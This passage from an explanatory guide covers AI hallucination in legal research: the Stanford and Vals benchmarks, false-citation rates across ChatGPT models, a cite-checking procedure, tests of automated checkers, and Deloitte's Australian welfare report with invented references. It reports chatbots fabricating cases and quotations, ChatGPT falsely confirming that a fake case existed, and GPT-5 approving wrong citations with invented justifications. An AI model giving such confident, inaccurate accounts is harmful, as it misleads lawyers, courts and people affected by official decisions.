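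LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That ratio is relative to Ask Practical Law AI, and it falls to about one and a half when the comparison is with Westlaw's research tool.

A few months later Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that the debate had ignored how much harm the errors do and how useful an answer containing an error can still be. This criticism has some merit, since Magesh and colleagues themselves grant that a citation to an overruled case may help a lawyer start on a question, and they recommend these products as the first step of research rather than the last. But their audit did not measure harm, so it cannot show how many of the errors would have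 mattered.

The researchers declare no conflicts of interest. They disclose that one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work with language models.

### How old the figures are

The results apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the first, and Pfeifer said the new version dealt with many of the problems. The researchers also saw answers change during testing.

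The article came out in a journal in 2025, which makes the figures look newer than they are. In June 2026 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) wrote that legal research systems with retrieval do hallucinate, "at rates of 17%-33%, according to a 2025 article". The present tense is wrong for those numbers, even if the general point holds. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to describe older versions of the products. A buyer today can use the study as a model for testing and as a reason to distrust the phrase "hallucination-free", but it is weak evidence of which company now has the better tool.

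### False citations across eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues, whose tests of citation checkers were discussed earlier, ran a separate experiment to see whether false citations had become less common as models improved, as many people expected. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

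The researchers counted only fabricated citations, meaning either an invented case or a case name attached to another case's reference. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of citations. By mid-2024 the rate had fallen to 1.23% with GPT-4o, but it then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

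Newer models also put more citations into each document, so at any given error rate, a document is more likely to contain a false one. If each citation had the same, independent chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. A brief with only five citations would have about the same chance, 76%, at GPT-3.5's 25% rate. In practice errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower all three figures.

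The citations have become harder to check as well. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations by other courts. For one of the GPT-4o models, the median was 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case and notice that something is wrong, but has to look up an obscure one.

These rates are a lower bound on the errors, as Liu and colleagues point out, because they leave out invented quotations, wrong pincites and real cases that do not support the claim. The 6.57% for ChatGPT is a share of citations, while the 17% that Magesh and colleagues found for Lexis+ AI is a share of whole answers and includes the subtler errors, so the two figures do not show that ChatGPT is safer.

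The experiment included no model later than GPT-5.1, so it cannot show whether the rise continued in models such as GPT-6 Luna, which Demir tested on a different task. Its results do weaken the assumption that a newer model always invents fewer cases than the one before.

### The Vals reports

More recently, Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. The February report covered four vendors' products, including Harvey and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Its scores do not measure legal research, which the company left for the second report.

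Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*, compared three specialist research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Several large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question that contained an error. The company collected the AI products' answers in July 2025. It removed details that would identify the source of each answer and had at least two lawyers or law librarians grade it.

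The final score gave 50% weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the cited sources and 10% to clarity. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the specialist products. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a minor factual error could still earn two. The accuracy score is therefore not the percentage of answers that were free of errors. If 60% of answers earned full marks, 30% earned two points and 10% earned none, the score would be 80%, although 40% of the answers had something wrong or missing. Similarly, an answer could earn one point out of three for sources even if some of its citations did not support it. Magesh and colleagues would have called both kinds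 of answer hallucinated. The report gives no separate rate for false citations, the figure a lawyer worried about sanctions would most want.

A product that gave no response scored zero, the same as one that gave a wrong answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, but ChatGPT often went on to answer from its general knowledge and earned some points that way. The scoring therefore rewarded answering without the right documents, which is the wrong behaviour in legal work. Kalai and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for creating the same incentive.

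The comparison with lawyers also needs care. The AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, but the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. The lawyers tended to write short answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the basic definition and one case, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%.

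Another question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them treated it as a real estate question. A firm that mostly asks questions full of trade terms could get a very different ranking from the one in the report.

The test was easier than real work in some ways. The questions specified where to search, for example "Search California primary law", so the test did not fully measure whether the products could find the right jurisdiction themselves. The dropped question accidentally tested this ability because it named the wrong jurisdiction, and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average,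 though ChatGPT's did not drop.

The biggest gap is in who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the field performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer. Blind grading and outside graders limit how much that could have affected the scores, but they don't correct for the withdrawals.

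Vals AI compared AI products working alone with lawyers working alone. At most firms, a lawyer will use the product and check its output, and the separate scores do not show how well the two would do together. The lawyer might remove most of the tool's errors by reading every source, or might pass them all on by trusting the tool.

### Running a trial in-house

Neither the Stanford study nor the Vals report shows how the current Westlaw and Lexis tools perform. In a 2024 post by Dahn, Thomson Reuters advised customers to compare the products for themselves, which can become a large project. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without arriving at hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work. A smaller trial can still measure something narrow, such as how often a tool misstates the law on the kind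 of matter the organisation handles.

1. Collect 200 questions from past work, or 50 if time is short, and remove anything that identifies a client. Have a lawyer write down each correct answer and its authority before anyone runs the tools. Keep some questions as people actually asked them, with facts missing and popular misconceptions left in.

2. Make about one question in ten rest on a false premise, such as a judge who never existed or a rule that the legislature has repealed. In another one in ten, ask for authority that does not exist. Report these results separately from the rest.

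3. Fix the grading rules in advance. Sort the answers into five groups: correct and supported, correct without a citation, correct with a citation that does not support it, wrong, and refused. On a false premise, give credit if the tool corrects the mistake or reports that it found nothing. Note how serious each error is, since a wrong page number and a reversed holding do not do the same harm.

4. Run every tool in the same week and start a new conversation for each question. Record the date and the product version. Ask some questions several times, because a tool can give different answers to the same question.

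5. Remove product names and telltale links, shuffle the answers, and give them to two graders who work separately. They should open every cited source. A third person settles disagreements.

6. Divide the errors by the number of questions asked, and then by the number of questions the tool actually answered. A tool that refuses a lot will look much worse on the second figure.

Grading will take most of the time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass. At that rate, grading two tools on 200 questions would take each grader roughly 70 to 130 hours, and 50 questions would take 17 to 33 hours.

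A small trial saves time but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a tool makes 3 errors in 50 answers, its measured error rate is 6%, but those questions may, by chance, have been unusually easy or hard for it. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as, roughly, the range of true error rates that fit the result.

| Errors found | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
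| 3 in 50 | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| 12 in 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| 30 in 500 | 6% | 4% to 8% |

A tool that answers all 50 trial questions correctly could still err once in every 15 answers. The intervals are also valid only if the trial questions resemble the ones people will ask later, and a larger sample cannot make up for questions that are too easy.

Comparing two tools is harder still. Since both get the same questions, only those that one tool got wrong and the other got right help tell them apart. Suppose the first tool alone was wrong on eight questions and the second alone was wrong on three. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the result is a weak reason to prefer the second.

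Three errors in 50 answers is good evidence that a tool gets fewer than a third of such questions wrong, but the sample is too small to distinguish an error rate of one in 50 from one in seven.

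## Checking citations before a draft is used

A tool that gets most of its citations right can still produce a draft with a false one, because a draft contains many citations. Liu and colleagues measured a false-citation rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in their ChatGPT experiment. At that rate, a brief with 40 case citations, all written by the model, would contain an average of 2.6 fabricated citations and have about a 93% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9343^40). At 1.23%, the best rate in the experiment, the average falls to 0.5 and the chance of at least one to about 39%.

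The 93% and 39% figures are correct only if one false citation in a brief makes another neither more nor less likely. The averages hold either way. Suppose half the briefs had no false citations and the other half had them at twice the 6.57% rate. The average would still be 2.6 per brief, but only about 50% of briefs would contain any, and those would contain about five each. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, so anyone who finds one fabricated citation should expect more in the same draft.

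### The procedure

Lawyers call this work cite-checking. The quick steps come first, because a citation that fails one of them needs no reading.

1. List every authority in the draft, with the statement it supports and any words in quotation marks. Include statutes, regulations, footnotes and short references such as "*Id.* at 815", which point back to the previous citation. Listing finds no errors by itself, but a citation that is missing from the list will escape every later step. Statements of law with no authority behind them belong on the list too, since a check of citations will pass over them.

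2. Look up each reference in a primary database, meaning one that holds the decisions or laws themselves. Westlaw, LexisNexis and the free CourtListener are examples for US cases, and for legislation the official publisher's site is best. Search by volume, reporter and page. This exposes a citation that leads nowhere. If nothing comes up, write "not found" rather than "fake" until someone has tried a second database and the court's own records. The lookup will pass an invented case whose numbers happen to belong to a real one.

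3. Compare the name, court and year in the draft with the case that the reference leads to. Searching by name alone is not enough, because a model can attach a real name to the wrong reference. After this step the fabricated citations should be gone, but every misquotation and every misgrounded citation is still there.

4. Open the opinion in the database and search it for the quoted words. Never use a copy that the chatbot supplies, since in *Mata* ChatGPT made up excerpts from the opinions as well as their citations. A short, distinctive run of words works best as a search term, because brackets and line breaks can defeat a longer one. Then compare the full quotation word by word, and see whether the court is speaking or a dissenting judge or one of the parties. An invented quotation will not survive this, but a false paraphrase will.

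5. Read enough of the opinion to confirm the holding. That usually means the facts, the question the court had to decide, its answer, and the pages around the cited passage. Then compare the case with the client's situation, since an accurate account of a rule is no use if a different rule applies. With a statute or regulation, read the definitions and exceptions and check which version was in force on the relevant date. This is the slowest step and the only one that reliably catches a misgrounded citation. It cannot reveal what later courts did to the case.

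6. Check the pincite against a copy that shows the official page numbers. Many free copies have none, and the honest entry is then "page not checked". A correct page number does not show that the writer has understood the page.

7. Run a citator to find out whether a later court has reversed or overruled the decision. A warning flag is a reason to read the later case, which may have rejected only one of several points. The lack of a flag is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unflagged case may itself rest on one that a court has overruled. CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, so this step normally needs a subscription or a law library that has one.

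8. Record who checked each citation, on what date, in which database and with what result. The record catches gaps in the work rather than errors in the draft. If someone edits a passage afterwards, its citations go back to step 2.

The fake *Varghese* opinion shows why all of these steps are needed. It cites other cases, which Judge Castel went through one at a time in the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). Six of them do not exist as cited, but each of the six citations leads to a page in a real volume of law reports where a different case appears. Someone who checked only whether there was a case at that page would have passed all six.

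| Citation in *Varghese* | What the reference leads to | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | 3 |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*; the real *Zicherman* is at 516 U.S. 217 | 3 |
| *In re PPI Enterprises*, 324 F.3d 197 | The right case, but from the Third Circuit, not the Second | 3 |
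| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The right case, without the quoted words | 4 |
| *Begier v. I.R.S.*, 496 U.S. 53 | The right case, but it does not discuss the point | 5 |

A hurried check could easily miss the problem with *Varghese*'s citation of *Begier*, because *Begier* is a Supreme Court decision about bankruptcy and *Varghese* cites it in a discussion of bankruptcy. But that discussion is about the automatic pause on lawsuits, while *Begier* is about whether a trustee can recover a debtor's payments to the tax authorities.

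Steps 2 and 3 alone would miss a large share of the errors. Demir reports that a public list of court matters involving AI errors had 2,203 entries by 19 October 2026. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The record in step 8 would have helped in *Mata* as well. Schwartz testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in Fastcase, his firm's research service. A record showing only those two cases as confirmed would have been hard for LoDuca to sign.

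### Why asking the model is no check

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he got the answer that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. A chatbot that does not search produces such an answer the same way it produces a citation, by continuing the text with likely words. *Varghese* already appears in the conversation as a real case, so "yes" is a likely continuation whether or not the case exists. The second answer therefore adds almost no evidence that it does.

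Starting a new conversation or asking a different model removes the earlier text but still leaves the model without a source to check against. Liu and colleagues tested how well models working from memory find errors in other people's briefs. GPT-5 missed about 42% of the errors, and 63% of the passages it flagged as errors were correct.

A chatbot that searches the web or a case database can check citations better than one that doesn't. The person checking should still open the opinion it finds rather than rely on the chatbot's description, because the opinion itself is the evidence.

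### Testing automatic checkers

Citation-checking software automates some of these steps. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test for such software, from 1,300 short pieces of legal text. They took 1,000 of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements of what a case held, which language models had written for the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The researchers checked all 300 against Westlaw and found errors in all but 42. They kept 390 of the 1,300 pieces for the final scoring.

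Most of the checkers were agents, meaning language models that can take a series of actions. They could look up a citation in CourtListener, open an opinion, search inside it, or search the web. Each agent kept a running list of the citations, marked each one as correct, false or pending, and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

The scoring uses recall, the share of the real errors that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are right. If a brief has ten errors and a checker flags twelve passages, six of them rightly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%. Neither measure is enough alone, because a checker could get perfect recall by flagging every citation, which would be useless, or perfect precision by flagging a single obvious fake and missing the rest.

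The table compares GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall, name mismatches | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Recall, misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
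| Recall, misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall, wrong pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

For every 100 errors in the test material, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised roughly 120 false warnings. Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures, weighted equally, into an F1 score, which was 68.8% for Claude Code and 55.0% for GPT-5. A lawyer may weigh them differently, and one with time to check every warning would probably prefer GPT-5 because it missed far fewer errors.

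*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gives GPT-5's recall as 82.8% overall and 18.2% for wrong pincites. The current version of the paper replaces both figures, but the new pincite figure is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

The scores may overstate the checkers' accuracy. The planted non-existent citations were unusually easy to catch, and a warning counted as right if the flagged passage contained the error, so a checker could get credit for finding one wrong word by flagging the whole paragraph. But some warnings marked false may have been right. The researchers corrected the answer key for the human mistakes that GPT-5 exposed, but they reviewed its apparent false alarms for only three of the five kinds of error.

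The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each and none with 18 or more. GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of them, often because it repeated a search that had already failed. The researchers traced 36.7% of its misses to the step limit and another 30.6% to more basic failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. GPT-5 used about 15 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation, so the 40-citation brief would take it roughly 175 steps. A long brief should therefore go to a checker in small pieces, and the output should list every citation with a verdict, including "not checked", so that readers don't mistake a citation the software never reached for one it passed.

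### False alarms

LePhantomCite contains far more errors than an ordinary draft. About a quarter of its citations contain an error, and the researchers say they chose the proportions to balance the test. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, because when they are rare, a checker has fewer errors to catch and more correct citations to flag by mistake.

On the test material, GPT-5 raised about 0.4 false warnings for each correct citation, and Claude Code about 0.06. If those rates held for the 40-citation brief, with 2.6 fabricated citations and 37.4 correct ones, GPT-5 would find all the fabricated citations but also raise about 15 false warnings. Claude Code would find about 2.3 and raise two or three false warnings. GPT-5's precision would drop from 41% to about 15%, and Claude Code's from 76% to about half. These estimates are rough because they assume that false warnings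 depend only on the number of correct citations.

Gaps in free case-law databases cause some of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from their collection of briefs, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those used a Westlaw or LexisNexis number, which a free database often cannot match to a case even when it holds the opinion. The test material included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%.

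A brief with 20 citations of this kind would therefore produce about 13 false warnings from Gemini, five from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. Usually about one in ten citations is of this kind, so a brief would need about 200 citations to contain 20 of them, although a shorter brief that relies on unpublished decisions could contain as many. The 40-citation brief would have about four, and GPT-5 would wrongly flag one of them.

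The better checkers searched other sources before giving a verdict. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 this way and left 33 unresolved. One was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, a decision of a federal trial court in South Carolina. Searching CourtListener for the number returned nothing, but a web search found a document from another federal court that cited the case. GPT-5 then searched Google Scholar, found nothing, and rightly did not treat that as proof that the case was fake. A person should still try to get the opinion, because a citation in another document does not show whether *Walters* supports the point.

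Claude Code kept its false alarms low by searching for the content of the case instead of its number. Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves the number unchecked. A real case name with another case's Westlaw number could therefore pass the check.

False alarms do the most harm to people who cannot check them. A lawyer with Westlaw can look up a flagged citation in a minute, but a self-represented litigant may have no way to do so and may delete a good authority.

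Scientific publishers have had the same problem. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of checkers for scientific references, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fake references. It also reported a significant rate of false positives, or warnings about correct references.

### When the checker has the right text

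About a fifth of the opinions retrieved by Liu and colleagues' agents had no page numbers or no usable text. In one run, GPT-5 found both of a brief's quotations from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* in the opinion but could not tell whether they were on pages 608–09. The blog post attributes GPT-5's poor results on pincites to lack of access, not lack of ability.

A newer test suggests that access to the cited text is only part of the explanation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations passages from court opinions and legal briefs, along with the text of the page each passage cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma kept the case but changed the page, they detected only 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52%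 to 83% of those in briefs. GPT-5 missed 44.5% of the wrong pages in opinions and 23% in briefs.

The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right subject. One opinion quoted a case about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino to support the rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and falsely wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context. It gave this kind of explanation for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who reads the explanation instead of the page is likely to find it convincing.

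Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. With these instructions, the models caught more errors but also rejected more correct citations. The table applies his rates for briefs to 40 citations, assuming four point to the wrong page and 36 are correct.

| Model | Wrong pages found | False warnings | Wrong pages found, strict | False warnings, strict |
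|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 18.3 | 3.6 | 21.4 |

GPT-4o finds about as many errors as the newer models, but it also flags half of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flags a correct citation, but it misses nearly half of the wrong pages without the stricter instructions.

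Some of the altered pages may support the claim, since courts often repeat themselves. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the models may be somewhat better than their scores suggest. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the casino example or others like it. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown.

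Models do better when they have the whole opinion and only need to judge whether it supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The dangerous error is to approve a claim that the opinion does not support. The seven models together approved 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those that it did not address. For claims that the opinion did not address, the rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3.

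Some of these approvals were based on the models' prior knowledge of the law. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The opinion gives only the section number of the traffic law, but models that matched the number to the offence approved the claim. The description is accurate, so this mistake is harmless, but a checker that relies on prior knowledge may miss a wrong citation when the claim itself is legally correct.

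### What to leave to a checker

Software can safely do the lookup in step 2 and most of the comparison in step 3, as long as it uses an ordinary database search and shows the record it found. A match on reference, name, court and year is strong evidence that the case exists, and a person can confirm it by opening the linked record. A plain text search is also better than a language model at finding an exact quotation. If the search finds no match, a person has to check the source, because the writer may have legitimately altered the quotation with brackets or an ellipsis.

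A checker can help reviewers decide which opinions to read first when they verify holdings. If it flags a citation, someone should read the opinion before deciding whether to delete the citation. Opinions behind unflagged citations also need to be read, because checkers are weakest at catching real cases that are on the right subject but do not support the claim. A checker that relies on CourtListener also cannot replace a citator and should not be the final authority on page numbers.

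A second checker built on a different model can catch some of what the first one misses. In Demir and Canbaz's test of seven models, at least three models erred on each of 290 claims, but all seven erred on only eight. Demir halved wrong citations by requiring two models to agree, and also calculated the best policy if one wrong citation is as bad as ten unnecessary reviews. For most pairs of models, that policy sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. In a court filing, a wrong citation can do far more harm than ten unnecessary reviews, so a suitably cautious policy would still have the lawyer read most of the cases.

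*Fighting Hallucinations*, by Black, describes several commercial citation checkers for lawyers. CiteSentinel, which starts at $19.99 per document, only confirms that cases are valid. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and colour-codes them as valid or invalid. BriefCatch RealityCheck also looks for misquotations and inaccurate holdings. Black describes what the products are meant to do but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. She advises buyers to ask which case-law database a product relies on and where the vendor stores uploaded drafts. Buyers may also want to ask whether "invalid" means that the software found a conflict or only that it found nothing.

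A vendor's own test is weak evidence, even an honest one, because people who build a checker tend to test it on the errors they had in mind. *HALLMARK* leaves its own checker out of its ranking for this reason. An office can run a small test itself by planting twenty errors in an old brief that a person has fully checked. The errors include some real cases that are on the right subject but do not support the claim, and the brief keeps its citations to unpublished decisions. The office then counts the errors that the checker finds and the good citations that it flags.

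## Preparing compliance documents and official reports

Compliance documents are the policies, assessments, reports and filings that an organisation uses to follow the rules or to show that it does. Unlike court filings, which opposing lawyers read, they are seldom read by anyone who gains from finding mistakes. A company's procedure for reporting data breaches, for example, may sit in a shared folder until a regulator inspects the company or something goes wrong, and staff follow it in the meantime.

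A wrong deadline in a compliance policy can last for years, and staff trained on it will break the rule even when they follow their training exactly. In *Mata*, by contrast, Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases within two weeks, before the judge had relied on any of them.

Official reports are somewhere in between. Governments publish them, so outsiders can check the footnotes, but no outsider has to.

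### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework stops or reduces the benefits of unemployed people who do not meet conditions such as looking for work. In the first quarter of 2025 it suspended payments to more than 280,000 people, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, an opposition party. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review whether the framework's software matched the law. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report on 4 July.

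The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes in Deloitte's report before publication. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. The corrections appear among the emails in the department's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025). The invented works in the published report had no links, so clicking through the footnotes would not have exposed them.

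Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem in Deloitte's report because he knew the field. A passage credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law, with a book he had never heard of. He said it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", as quoted in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). He then looked for other errors and, he told Accounting Times, "just discovered more and more".

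The false references ranged from invented books to small slips:

| What Deloitte cited | What exists |
|---|---|
| Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | No such book. The report cited it six times, with different page numbers each time |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | No such article |
| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | An article by Carney in the same journal issue with a different title |
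| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 | No such sections |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, Report No 3 of 2017 | Report No 2 |

A journalist sent questions about the first three on 22 August. The department's deputy secretary, Rishniw, gave Deloitte until the end of the day to answer (*Urgent response requested*, 2025). Deloitte replied that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. That afternoon it sent the department a proposed press statement attributing the problem to "a few titles" that did not fully match their sources, although the book and the Adams article did not exist.

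Five days later, the journalist reported an error in the body of the report. Deloitte had discussed *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about "robodebt", an automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments. It quoted two sentences on the burden of proof from "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and she had issued consent orders (orders agreed by both sides), which contain neither the quotation nor a paragraph 25. Looking up the citation, [2021] FCA 1019, would have revealed the error, because it leads to an unrelated migration case. The year in the citation is also wrong, since *Amato* was decided in November 2019.

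### How the errors got in

Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter on 2 September that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chatbot, after finishing the review itself. They asked the software to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete draft citations in the right style, using a list of sources they supplied.

Completing a citation means supplying a title, volume or page that the draft lacks, and language models are worst at recalling these details. Shortening a text means writing a new one. Both tasks look clerical, though, which may be why nobody checked the results closely enough. Deloitte had trained the team to compare all such output with the source material, and its reviewers corrected some errors but missed others. It is unclear from the letter how a nonexistent book came to have six sets of page numbers if the source list contained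 only real works.

The department had agreed to one use of AI, a tool on its own system for analysing computer code, but not to the editing. In the same letter, Deloitte wrote that it had told the department about the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct the record. Deloitte did so four days later, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

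Rishniw also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and the firm's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid that sum, about 22% of the price. Its chief executive apologised in October and accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

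The corrected report appeared on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of the country. More than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted and the reference list rewritten (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The report disclosed only the use of the approved AI tool for analysing code, which caused no known problem. HCAMag points out that it left out the chatbots that had produced the errors.

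The corrected report also contained errors. Deloitte had put its chief risk officer in charge of the review and told officials that the reviewers had used no AI, but within two weeks *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported new citation errors. On 3 February 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the September text of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with the version now on its website "to address identified corrections".

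Checking references by hand is difficult, and errors can slip through. The released papers include a line-by-line check of the original report's references, which marks about a third of roughly 140 entries for review. Many of the problems are small, such as a misspelt name or an old link. The report cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report under the wrong number five times, but the checker flagged only three of those and marked the other two "accurate". The checklist also had no column for whether a source supported the sentence citing it, so "accurate" meant at most that the work existed as described.

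### Did the findings survive?

Deloitte and the department both maintain that the corrections changed no finding or recommendation. They have a good argument, because the central findings concern software and record-keeping, and the team reached them by analysing code, reading internal documents and interviewing staff. If the department had no record of why it suspended somebody's payment, that remains true whether or not the book attributed to Burton Crawford exists.

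Independent evidence supports the report's conclusions. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the framework had wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 jobseekers' payments. Rudge himself was reluctant to dismiss the whole report as illegitimate because its conclusions agree with other widespread evidence, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

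The report's legal and theoretical passages are less well supported. Deloitte's first list of corrections replaced all six citations of the invented book with the same book chapter, by Burton Crawford and two others, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article on social security with a real article of hers on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. Two academics told Karp that they questioned the relevance of their work to the passages that now cited it. HCAMag quotes Rudge as saying that the new version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims had never rested on a particular source.

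Rudge's inference is persuasive because a writer who had read a source and then garbled the reference could have restored the right one. If the writer has to look for a source afterwards, the claim came first, and the honest correction is to check whether it is true and delete it if there is no evidence.

The Carney citation shows that getting the title right may not be enough. Deloitte cited him to support building the software from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", or overly rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because modular software could make the system more flexible. That may be so, but the argument is Deloitte's, and a footnote to Carney without explanation suggests that he made it.

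The Greens still relied on the report's findings to call for an end to payment suspensions, in the same press release in which they demanded a full refund and wrote that the work would fail a first-year university assessment. The two positions are compatible if the findings rest on the code and the interviews, but a reader of the release cannot tell which parts of the report do.

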